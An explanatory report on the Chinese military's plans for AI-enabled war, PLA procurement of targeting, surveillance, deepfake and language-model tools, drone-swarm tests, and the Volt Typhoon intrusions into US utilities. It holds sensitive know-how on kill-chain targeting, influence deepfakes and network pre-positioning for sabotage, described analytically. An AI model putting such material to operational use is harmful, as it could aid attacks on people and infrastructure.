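# China's preparations for AI-enabled war and the US debate over an "infinite race" in military AI

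## How China's military expects artificial intelligence to change war

Leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change how armed forces find targets, choose between plans and coordinate attacks, and they have made the technology a central aim of the PLA's modernization. This has started a debate in the United States over whether China is systematically preparing for a war fought with AI and what the United States should do.

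Both depend on what Chinese officers think AI is for. The core of their theory is a view of how a modern military power loses, which is older than the current generation of AI.

### A party's army in its third phase

The PLA, founded in 1927, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Its officers swear loyalty to the party, and Xi Jinping chairs its high command, the Central Military Commission, which is a party body. In *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing for a course at the US National Defense University, Wuthnow (2026) puts China's official military budget for 2026 at $281 billion and a fuller count at more than $350 billion, compared with $901 billion for the United States. Wuthnow also lists Taiwan as the primary opponent in China's 1993 military strategy, and Taiwan and the United States together from 2004.

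Chinese leaders divide military modernization into three phases. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers, explains how each phase builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern ships, aircraft and vehicles comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization connects this equipment so that it produces data that units can share. Intelligentization adds AI to handle the resulting data, which is too much for human staffs, and to automate some of the weapons.

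The phases overlap in time. China's strategy first took "informationized conditions" as its starting point in 2004, while much of the force still lacked modern equipment. In 2020 the leadership set a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, of speeding up the "integrated development" of all three phases. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) interprets this as a decision to pursue the phases at the same time rather than one after another. The PLA also aims to basically complete its modernization by 2035 and to become a "world-class" force by 2049.

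On 10 March 2026 a PLA spokesman named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending, the first time the word had appeared there, according to Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert Guo interviewed, said that mechanization was basically complete and informatization well advanced, but that intelligentization had only just begun.

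### Civilian technology and a new chain of command

China's state-owned arms makers have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentization needs, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial companies, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined thousands of PLA requests for bids. Military-civil fusion, the policy behind this, draws civilian companies, universities and laboratories into military development. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of the commission that runs it in 2017. In AI, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the policy works through fairly ordinary channels: conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. These give the PLA a way to learn of commercial advances and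 adapt them. Stokes calls the policy's scope ambiguous in practice, and a Chinese company's presence at a fusion conference is weak evidence that its products end up in weapons.

The PLA has also reorganized the units that handle information. From 2016 a single body, the Strategic Support Force, ran space, cyber and electronic warfare for the whole military. Xi dissolved it in April 2024. Three separate forces now answer directly to the Central Military Commission:

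- The Aerospace Force has the space mission.
- The Cyberspace Force conducts cyber operations, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations.
- The Information Support Force, the only newly created one, runs the PLA's networks and provides communications to every other part of the military.

The last of these matters most for AI, because a model that recommends targets is useless to a commander who cannot receive sensor data or pass on orders. Wang and colleagues quote Zhou Xiaoli, a researcher at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who describes the battlefield network as the foundation for everything else. In June 2025 the PLA gave the new force its own engineering university, with degrees in subjects such as big data and the electromagnetic spectrum.

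### Winning by paralysis

The PLA intends to use AI for system destruction warfare. The theory holds that a belligerent can win by paralysing the networks, sensors and command posts that hold an enemy force together, without sinking every ship or shooting down every aircraft. According to Wuthnow, the enemy loses both the ability and the will to resist once its "operational system" stops working, provided that one's own still works.

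PLA writers usually divide such a system into five parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance and intelligence, "information confrontation" (which covers cyber and electronic warfare) and support. They describe four ways to attack it. An attacker can cut the flow of information by hitting data links and network sites. It can disable essential functions, such as command or reconnaissance. It can destroy the physical sites those functions depend on. Or it can disrupt the timing of the enemy's cycle of finding a target, deciding, attacking and checking the result.

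The theory suits a war against an opponent like the United States. American forces are powerful because they are networked, but Stokes explains that networking also makes them depend on one another. A fighter may rely on a satellite to find its target and a tanker for fuel, and without them even an excellent aircraft may be of little use.

None of this requires AI. Wuthnow traces the move from a "war of annihilation" to a campaign against key points back to 1993. What AI changes is whether anyone could carry out such a campaign against a large force that keeps moving and repairing itself. From 2021 PLA writings began to discuss a newer idea, multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon calls the PLA's "core operational concept". A "domain" here is a place where forces fight: land, sea, air, space, cyberspace or the electromagnetic spectrum. The concept amounts to a procedure for finding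 and hitting the points that matter:

1. Sensors collect. Satellites, drones, aircraft and long-range radars pick up ships, signals and movements. By the Pentagon's count China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance at the end of 2024.
2. Software fuses the data. It works out that a radar echo, a radio signal and a blurred image all come from one ship on one course.
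3. Software and staff look for a weak point, such as a relay aircraft or a command post on which many other units depend.
4. A commander decides, perhaps with a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses the data and recommends targets or plans.
5. Weapons strike. The weapon may be a missile, a jammer or a cyberattack. Sensors then check the damage and the cycle starts again.

PLA researchers are working on almost every step of this sequence, which soldiers call a kill chain. The studies that Wang and colleagues collected include methods for recognizing radar jamming, classifying aircraft by their flight patterns, tracking ships, and guessing whether an approaching drone is a scout, an attacker or a decoy. In 2025, two officers of an air defence brigade opposite Taiwan proposed that headquarters stop assigning targets to particular units in advance and instead publish a running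 list of targets. Software would then match each target to the best available weapon, roughly as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

AI suits some steps in the chain better than others. Wang and colleagues judge that existing systems detect and classify objects well. They consider tactical decisions harder, because these require a reliable model of how the physical world and other people will behave, which the systems of late 2025 lacked. This difference explains why so much of the Chinese research concerns the early steps. The judgment covers only one generation of models, and new generations arrive quickly.

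### What a faster decision buys

Chinese writers return constantly to speed, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a satellite fixes the position of a warship that can travel at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles an hour. If 30 minutes pass before a weapon arrives, the ship may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of the original fix. If three minutes pass, it has moved at most 1.5. For speed $v$ and delay $t$, the area in which the ship might be is

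$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

which gives about 707 square nautical miles in the slow case and about 7 in the fast one. Cutting the delay tenfold shrinks the area to be searched a hundredfold. A missile's own sensor sees only a limited patch of sea, so this can be the difference between a hit and an empty stretch of water.

The hundredfold gain is a best case. Software can speed up data handling and weapon selection, but the missile's flight still takes time. If the 30 minutes and three minutes cover only the time before launch, and the flight takes another ten, the totals are 40 and 13 minutes, and the search area shrinks only about ninefold. Errors in the first fix also reduce the gain. If the satellite was wrong by one nautical mile, the two search circles in the original example have radii of 16 and 2.5 nautical miles, and the improvement falls to a factor of about 41. An attacker can recover some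 of the lost gain by sending the missile updated positions in flight, but this again requires working data links, which the other side will be trying to cut.

Speed helps most where slow staff work and slow networks cause most of the delay, and it helps only if the data is right. Some PLA analysts expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than lift it, since an enemy can feed a targeting system fake signals, maps and video.

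### Making up for inexperienced officers

The PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades. Its own critics use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make decisions on their own, deploy forces, or cope with surprises. Many militaries want decision-support systems, but Probasco and colleagues find that such systems are particularly important to the PLA, which hopes they will compensate for these weaknesses.

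An officer who could not devise a good plan under pressure may still be able to choose sensibly among several that software has drawn up and compared. The most ambitious version of such software, which Chinese experts call a "command brain", would help to direct a whole battle. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) describes it as a distant prospect. Simulation is closer, and would give practice to troops who have never seen combat and generate data from which a future command system could learn. Nouwens adds that if corruption in the senior ranks continues, party leaders may come to want automated command as insurance against disloyal commanders.

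PLA writers see a problem with using AI to compensate for weak officers. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that results depend on users who ask the right questions and know what a model cannot do. PLA units also make decisions by consensus, with political commissars and party committees involved, so producing a plan in ten seconds with software helps little if a committee then takes an hour to approve it.

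### The cognitive domain

Chinese strategists also aim to influence how enemy commanders interpret what they see before acting on it. They call this area of conflict the cognitive domain. Probasco and colleagues, following PLA usage, define it as the emotions, perceptions, beliefs, values and reasoning that shape decisions. The target might be a general who hesitates because of a convincing but false report, or a population that stops supporting a war.

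This closely fits the theory of paralysis, because a headquarters that no longer trusts its own information is disabled in much the same way as one that has lost its communications. AI makes such operations cheaper by generating fabricated video or tailoring messages to particular audiences, and the PLA has requested bids for such tools. Several Chinese articles in RAND's collection also warn that an enemy could use AI-generated disinformation to distort the PLA's own judgment. One describes "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the patterns that an algorithm has picked out.

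### What PLA Daily concluded from the Iran war

The US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026 gave Chinese analysts a large campaign to study. In early March, about a week after the strikes began, US Central Command said its forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. It credited AI tools with helping manage the enormous amounts of data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

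On 23 April, commentators in *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, concluded that war driven by AI had reached a "turning point". According to *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu's report for the *South China Morning Post*, they held that the United States had for the first time used AI across the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning strikes and assessing the results. They took this as practical proof of AI's military value, called the technology a "core engine" of change in warfare, and urged the PLA to adopt it faster.

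Most of the commentary set out what the PLA should do. In Liu's fuller account, the proposals begin with battlefield awareness systems that track an enemy in real time and predict its intentions. Commanders would have software that simulates a battle, generates several plans and compares them numerically, and that responds to sudden threats within seconds. Supply officers would get forecasts of what will break or run out, and uncrewed vehicles for the dangerous last stretch to the front. Weapons would home in on targets despite jamming, and drones would form swarms under a "human-in-the-loop" principle, with people and machines dividing the work. The commentators also wanted "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an opponent's kill chain, a form of system destruction warfare directed at the opponent's AI.

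The Iran war is weaker evidence than *PLA Daily* suggested. It showed what American forces could do with American data and experience, but it did not test China's military. Some PLA researchers drew more careful lessons. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, surveyed their writings in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Kuang Lasheng, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued that the American algorithms worked quickly because years of spying, technical collection and rehearsal had supplied them with data. Kuang warned that even a powerful algorithm produces little of value from stale information. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, of the same academy, saw merit in Iran's cheap drones, which used up far more expensive interceptors.

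Graham also found that the war had largely confirmed what these researchers already believed. The war should count for a little less as evidence, because analysts who look for a contest between systems will probably find one in most modern wars.

### Doctrine and opinion

The PLA's highest official guidance is the secret military strategic guidelines, in which the Central Military Commission sets out whom the PLA should prepare to fight and how. The Pentagon believes that the commission last completed a revision in 2019 and probably began another in late 2022. Binding doctrine is set at a lower level, in the Joint Operations Outline of November 2020 and the dozens of more specialized texts that the PLA is still issuing under it. Multi-domain precision warfare falls between these levels and links general strategy to the rules for operations and training.

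The Pentagon assesses that the PLA is still developing its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for AI. The leadership's public statements, such as the 2027 goal and the 2026 spending priorities, establish that intelligentization is policy but contain very little about how the PLA would fight. Most of the detail comes from *PLA Daily* commentaries, which are officially approved but are not orders, and from articles by individual officers and academics, who may be explaining policy, lobbying for a budget or exploring their own ideas.

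The difference matters most on the question of human control. On 11 March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that "human primacy" must govern military AI and that all such weapons must stay under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). Some officers' essays contrast sharply with that statement. Major General Zeng Haiqing has written of intelligent systems that make "instant kills" possible, and the two air defence officers wanted their software to close the kill chain autonomously. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, an Asia Society newsletter, call Beijing's position hypocritical. But they also report that PLA commentary consistently insists on human supervision, often in the same articles that ask for more autonomy. Jiang was answering a question about American conduct, and a general's essay is not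 binding, so neither is a good guide to how much autonomy the PLA will give its machines.

Ideas that recur across Chinese military writing are a better guide to the military's thinking than any single text. Wang and colleagues found that between January 2024 and July 2025, *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains. The contributors came from combat brigades, a provincial command and the main military academies.

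## What China's military is buying and building

Purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than officers' writing about how AI will speed up the kill chain, because buying software requires the PLA to commit money and staff time. Probasco and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. These documents describe what the PLA needs and invite companies to bid.

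### How the researchers chose the documents

The researchers used keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini language model to pick out AI-related notices from a larger set of procurement notices. The model also translated the notices and extracted project details. The researchers then read a large subset, consulting the original Chinese, and selected requests that concerned command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance or targeting. They mostly left robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers.

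Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes hardware that may enable AI and the collection, processing or labelling of data, so a face-recognition camera for a barracks gate can count as well as a targeting algorithm. The researchers also usually included ambiguous notices on space or cyber operations. The PLA's interest is clearly wide, but the 9,000 requests represent far fewer than 9,000 AI weapons.

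The dataset contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems in it, so it probably omits the PLA's most secret and expensive programmes. They did not count requests by task or technique, because some notices are vague and others cover several tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" requests for finding undersea targets means 20 or 500. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite them individually because they are sensitive, so anyone who wants to check a claim has to ask the researchers.

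A requested system may also never have been delivered, and the researchers do not know how well any of the products performed or whether the PLA adopted them. Their study is good evidence that some part of the PLA asked for a particular product, but much weaker evidence of how the PLA ranks its priorities.

### Decision support and targeting

The PLA wants decision-support systems at every level of command. It sought software for its senior leaders that would gather news, social media posts and business data, display world events on a map, and predict political tension, social unrest and natural disasters. Probasco and colleagues see a risk that such software could lead to miscalculation. If Chinese leaders use it to interpret a crisis, American diplomats will have to consider how an algorithm will process their signals as well as how people will interpret them.

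Nearer the battlefield, the PLA asked for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire, and for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Nobody can fly 80 aircraft by hand, so the aircraft would have to steer, keep their spacing and divide up most of the work themselves. Because the Earth curves, a ground station at sea level has a direct radio path to an aircraft 200 miles away only if the aircraft flies above roughly 20,000 feet. Lower aircraft need a relay, such as another drone or a satellite, and an enemy can jam the relay.

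Most of the PLA's targeting requests, like much of the research in RAND's collection, concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, which are the early steps of the kill chain. Units wanted software to recognize objects by combining satellite radar, photographs and video, to spot camouflaged soldiers, and to help missiles distinguish their targets from surrounding clutter.

A few requests were for algorithms that judge structural damage from drone pictures. The Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle to assess damage quickly enough to recommend a second strike on a target in Taiwan, because doing so requires complicated coordination between forces. That coordination may be a bigger obstacle than software, and better image analysis would not fix it.

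### Ships, submarines and satellites

Probasco and colleagues noticed the PLA's persistent focus on the sea. Software needs a record of what is normal before it can flag a suspicious ship or sound. The PLA asked for AI that learns routine traffic patterns from the position signals most vessels broadcast for safety, and for models that predict tides, waves and fog. It also wanted data on underwater noise, and on salinity and temperature, which change how sound travels through water and therefore how far away sonar can detect a submarine.

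Fishing fleets and weather forecasters also use much of this data, but the researchers assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer. Other requests were clearly military. The PLA sought software to recognize submarines from sonar data, improve the homing of torpedoes, and build three-dimensional images of small underwater targets. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan.

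*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the same three researchers, says that China has already deployed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and that it eventually aims to track US submarines around the globe. Working sensors are stronger evidence of capability than a request, although mapping an ocean is far easier than finding a quiet submarine in it.

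For operations in space, the PLA asked for algorithms that determine a satellite's orbit and orientation, and for ways to observe high satellites from lower ones. The *Foreign Affairs* essay also mentions small robots that could latch on to a satellite and disable it. The space requests are the shortest in the dataset and the hardest to interpret. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" may refer to ordinary object detection, and an "algorithm" for predicting orbits may be orbital mechanics with no AI in it. The Pentagon reports that China fields ground-based jammers and has deployed several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellites, but it does not describe either as an AI system.

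### Surveillance, deepfakes and cyber defence

Much of the surveillance equipment is for guarding bases in China. For one security system, the PLA wanted more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another needed storage for five million faces and five million vehicles. The PLA also sought tools to recover deleted data from phones, search payment records for signs of gambling, and screen the online activity of thousands of people. These tools may be mainly for monitoring soldiers, since a gambling habit makes a person easier to blackmail, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell from the notices.

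In its most detailed deepfake request, the PLA described a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Operators would search it, replace faces in a video and generate new scenes with speech. The PLA also asked for a deepfake detector, with four models and three test datasets, and for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet. Deepfakes appeal to the PLA partly because it lacks skilled staff. Chinese military researchers have complained that it has too few people who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to produce convincing material, according to an earlier Pentagon report quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*.

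Another part of the Chinese state already uses such fakes. The Pentagon says that Spamouflage, an online influence operation linked to the Ministry of Public Security, has spread AI-generated content, and that its accounts tried to amplify a deepfake video of the Philippine president in August 2024. That ministry runs China's police, so the case does not show whether the PLA ever received its library.

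The requests for cyber defence were mostly routine, covering intrusion detection, hidden backdoors and displays of network traffic. In a more aggressive request, the PLA sought a platform with "honeypots", decoy systems that attract intruders so that defenders can watch them, and with tools to trace an attack to its origin. Another request was for AI to test the strength of encryption methods, probably including MISTY1, which Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suspect that the PLA wants to read old intercepted messages as well as protect its own. They are not certain that all of these cyber systems use AI.

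### Small budgets and short deadlines

Most of the requests have relatively small budgets, and suppliers often have only three to six months to finish after signing a contract. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. If the PLA spends a little on each of many projects, it can afford for most to fail, and it learns within half a year which deserve more money. Publishing the requests also brings in companies from outside the traditional arms industry, which may be why the PLA is so candid about sensitive subjects.

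Some of the deadlines may be short because the products already exist, so a supplier can deliver in three months. Many of the notices are for face recognition, translation or network monitoring, which companies already sell commercially. The PLA gets technology quickly whether it buys existing products or runs experiments, but it would learn something new about how to fight only from the experiments. Many notices also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the youngest companies.

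McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined the next stage, contracts that the PLA had awarded. They found 2,857 AI-related award notices and 1,560 winning organizations for the same two years. Nearly four in five winners won just one contract, as one would expect from a buyer trying out many suppliers. Of the 338 that won two or more, close to three-quarters were nontraditional vendors that reported no state ownership.

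The PLA may publish several notices for one project, such as a statement of intent followed by a tender, and it may not publish every award. Dividing 2,857 by 9,000 therefore can't be treated as a success rate.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", which extends the kill chain by connecting many sensors to many weapons. Others covered tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones, and making swarms respond better to changes in radio frequencies. By signing a contract, the PLA goes beyond requesting a system and commits money to a supplier, but the kill web may still fail.

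### DeepSeek and other language models

Some of the requests were for large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to analyse and produce language. The PLA wanted them to gather material for influencing foreign audiences and to scan the internet for early signs of an epidemic. Probasco and colleagues found requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023 that trained them on American hardware, and for chips designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD. The PLA has also awarded contracts to 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan, including some of the company's largest, for integrating DeepSeek's models.

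The Pentagon's December 2025 report says that Chinese companies and universities narrowed the gap with the leading American models during 2024. It lists three potential military uses for such models: writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers, and tailoring content for influence campaigns. It does not identify a PLA headquarters that relies on a language model to run operations.

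The Pentagon is more specific about hacking, saying that Chinese state-affiliated hackers have used AI to help scout networks, trick people into giving up access, and refine the commands they run. It describes AI models from 2024, which are old by the field's standards.

### Weapons on show

The procurement study largely left out uncrewed vehicles and aircraft, but these have appeared at public events. At the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024, Chinese companies exhibited a model of a two-seat J-20 stealth fighter meant to control "loyal wingmen", drones that accompany a crewed aircraft. They also showed truck-mounted drone launchers and aircraft that could release swarms. The Pentagon judged the advertised AI features to be either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" functions for narrow tasks. Uncrewed systems that China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to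 program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

The PLA put on a larger display at its Victory Day parade in September 2025, with uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly with piloted aircraft. The *Foreign Affairs* essay describes these as a sign of Beijing's ambition to erode America's technological edge. The PLA also unveiled a robotic "wolf" for ground combat, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington research institute. The parade is decent evidence that these vehicles exist but almost none of how autonomous they are, because spectators cannot see software.

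### What the PLA tested and used in 2026

The public record is most complete for drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and said that one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. According to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*, some drones would scout while others jammed, acted as decoys or attacked. The developers had also tested an algorithm that lets drones plan their own routes under electronic interference.

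In March the same broadcaster showed Atlas, a drone swarm system that carries the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned arms maker. According to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026), each launch vehicle holds 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, emptying in about two and a half minutes. One command vehicle can control 96 drones. In a test at a range, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and launched drones.

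Atlas is a rare case in which a product can be compared with an earlier PLA request. The PLA had asked to control 80 airborne assets over 200 miles. Atlas has a stated capacity of 96 drones, but the published details do not include control over that distance, and nothing publicly connects the two projects. Choosing between three targets on a friendly test range is also much easier than doing so in a city or under attack.

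CETC itself described the gaps in a September article, which Global Times reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The company considers swarms of a single drone type mature, able to change formation, allocate tasks and recover from losses. It says work remains on coordinating air, ground and sea drones, detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings, and inventing new tactics against an opponent who reacts. A manufacturer's admissions are more credible than its praise for its own product in state media, and these gaps cover much of what a capable enemy would exploit. CETC also wrote that China was speeding up its move from "isolated experiments and small-scale demonstrations" to systematic deployment, which implies that the move is incomplete.

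Ordinary Chinese units have begun training with wingman drones, mostly in simulation. UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training* (November 2026) reports that an aviation brigade in southern China now trains young fighter pilots alongside virtual wingmen in ground simulators, where they face several waves of enemy aircraft and electronic interference. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) describes official footage of a real GJ-11, a stealth combat drone, flying in formation with J-20 and J-16 fighters. It also cites a US Air Force institute's finding that PLA units have been testing combined tactics since at least 2024. The PLA probably expects to give junior pilots such drones, since it is training them this way, but the simulator training doesn't show how many drones it has or how well they make decisions on their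 own.

Ground robots seem closer to routine use. In April 2026 the Cypriot outlet SigmaLive reported an assault exercise in a mock city (*Ο στρατός της Κίνας εκπαιδεύεται με ρομποτικά σκυλιά και drone επίθεσης*). Attack drones and vehicles loaded with explosives cleared the way, robotic "wolves" gave covering fire, and a tracked vehicle carried a machine gun, a rocket launcher and an anti-tank missile. Soldiers who took part said such training had become standard practice. Some of the drones were first-person-view models, which a pilot normally steers by video, so the exercise is better evidence that the PLA uses uncrewed equipment than that it uses AI.

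The clearest sign that China's military has AI-like functions in service is its satellite surveillance. The Pentagon says that China is "investing in and fielding" new surveillance technologies, including automated detection and tracking from low-orbit satellites, but it is unclear from that wording how much already works. The Pentagon also reports that a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance during an exercise around Taiwan in October 2024. It says the large WZ-9 drone appeared "semi-operational" that December. Neither example shows how much the aircraft did without a human operator.

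In the table, "tested" covers trials and exercises, "displayed" covers models as well as working hardware, and "fielded" means in normal service. A dash means the sources named above give no clear evidence.

| Capability | Requested | Tested | Displayed | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Event forecasts, planning aids | — | — | — |
| Target recognition | Software combining radar, photographs and video | — | — | Some automated tracking from satellites, according to the Pentagon |
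| Submarine detection | Sonar recognition, ocean data | — | — | Ocean and space sensors; role of AI unclear |
| Counter-space | Orbit and detection algorithms | — | — | Jammers and lasers, not described as AI |
| Base surveillance | Face, gait and vehicle recognition | — | — | — |
| Deepfakes | Media library, detector, portable systems | — | — | Used by an operation linked to the police ministry; no clear evidence for the PLA |
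| Cyber defence | Intrusion detection, honeypots | — | — | — |
| Language models | DeepSeek models; some contracts awarded | — | — | AI used by state-affiliated hackers; no clear evidence for PLA headquarters |
| Drone swarms | Control of more than 80 airborne assets | University test and Atlas, 2026 | Launchers at Zhuhai, 2024 | — |
| Wingman drones | — | Joint flights and combined tactics | Parade, 2025 | Simulator training only |
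| Ground robots | Robotic dogs for surveillance | Urban assault exercise, 2026 | Parade, 2025 | Standard in training, according to soldiers in one exercise |

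## Access to rival networks before a war

A strategy of paralysis requires work in peacetime, because hackers who want to cut an opponent's power or communications on the first day of a war need to be inside the right networks already. The United States and its allies say that Chinese hackers have been doing this work in American networks for years. The evidence of the break-ins is strong, but their purpose is harder to establish.

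### One intrusion, three uses

Espionage means copying information from a network while leaving it running. Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access and keeping it, so that the intruder can disrupt the network in a war. An attack disrupts the network, for example by erasing files, cutting off a service or damaging machinery. In March 2026, a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company, according to the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

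Spying, keeping access for later and sabotage all begin in the same way. Suppose a hacker steals an administrator's password at an electricity company. The hacker can then read the engineers' diagrams, come back next year or shut down equipment. Until the day of an attack, the company's security staff see only a stranger using a valid password. Even the theft of the diagrams doesn't reveal the hacker's purpose, because a spy might want them for a report on the American grid, while a saboteur needs them to know which switches to target.

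Investigators have to infer the purpose from what a network holds, what the intruders do there and which other networks they have entered.

### A small town's utility

In November 2023 the FBI told Nick Lawler, who manages the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Chinese hackers had broken into its network. The town has about 10,000 residents and is not a major supplier to the government or a military base. Officials told Lawler that his utility was one of 200, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*.

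Tim Haugh, who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command until April 2025, told CBS that the network offered no economic advantage and no foreign intelligence, so "the only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict". He thought trouble at home would distract the United States and slow its mobilization for a crisis in the Pacific.

The network did hold something worth stealing, though. Dragos, a security company that helped to remove the intruders, found that they had been collecting data on the systems that run physical equipment, but had taken no sensitive customer data. In Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*, Dragos's founder, Robert Lee, described a similar break-in at an unnamed utility, where the hackers took maps and control-system information that would help someone cut the power later. This weakens Haugh's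 premise but supports the conclusion, since such data is far more useful to a saboteur than to an ordinary spy.

Littleton may also have been an easy target rather than a chosen one. The hackers came in through a year-old firewall flaw, according to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article, and anyone who scans millions of devices will find some small towns with outdated firewalls. But that does not explain why they stayed for more than 300 days and looked for the control systems. They never reached those systems because the utility kept them on a separate part of its network.

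### Volt Typhoon

Western companies and governments call the group behind the Littleton intrusion Volt Typhoon and attribute it to the Chinese state. Microsoft and five allied governments exposed it in May 2023. Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted infrastructure in Guam, a US territory with important military bases. It judged with "moderate confidence" that the hackers were developing the ability to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, according to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*.

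The US agencies went further in a February 2024 joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI confirmed that the group had broken into multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. They found signs that it had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, and concluded with "high confidence" that it was pre-positioning itself to disrupt physical operations.

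Their main evidence was that the hackers did little after stealing passwords, whereas spies would normally keep extracting documents. The hackers returned to the same organizations over several years to steal current passwords. In one confirmed case, they moved from the office network into a control system and could have entered another.

The advisory refers to "a major crisis or conflict with the United States" but does not mention Taiwan, so connecting the intrusions to Taiwan is a further inference. Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, and American forces would need Guam's communications, as well as ports and electricity in the United States, to fight one. Mike Gallagher, then chair of a House committee on China, gave Taiwan as the example at a hearing in January 2024 and compared the intrusions to placing bombs on bridges and in power plants, according to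 Landers (2024), writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers.

Senator Mike Rounds offered CBS another explanation, that China wants to deter the United States by showing what it could disrupt. The group's secrecy suggests that deterrence is not the main purpose, because the United States can't be deterred by access it doesn't know about. China could still reveal some of its access during a crisis, and American publicity has already produced some of the deterrent effect.

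China denies the American claims. Its foreign ministry called them "extremely irresponsible" and accused the United States of carrying out cyberattacks itself, according to *FBI*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice. The denial does not address the technical findings, which come from several governments and from companies that investigated separately. Those findings are stronger evidence that China was responsible than they are for any one account of its plans, and the 2024 advisory does not say whether the hackers work for the PLA.

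In a briefing reposted by SoylentNews (2026), Lee told reporters that the group was still breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies in 2025, even after it had been exposed, and had got inside the systems that manage industrial processes. He said nothing the hackers took was useful as intellectual property. Dragos sells protection for such systems and gains from alarm about them, but its account matches the government's.

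In October 2026, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen described a network of hijacked routers and other devices that Volt Typhoon had used for three years to hide its most sensitive work. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that they had notified hundreds of victims, most often in Hawaii, California and Texas, which host bases and supply routes for US operations in the Pacific. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, warned against treating the number of victims as a complete record of the group's activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026).

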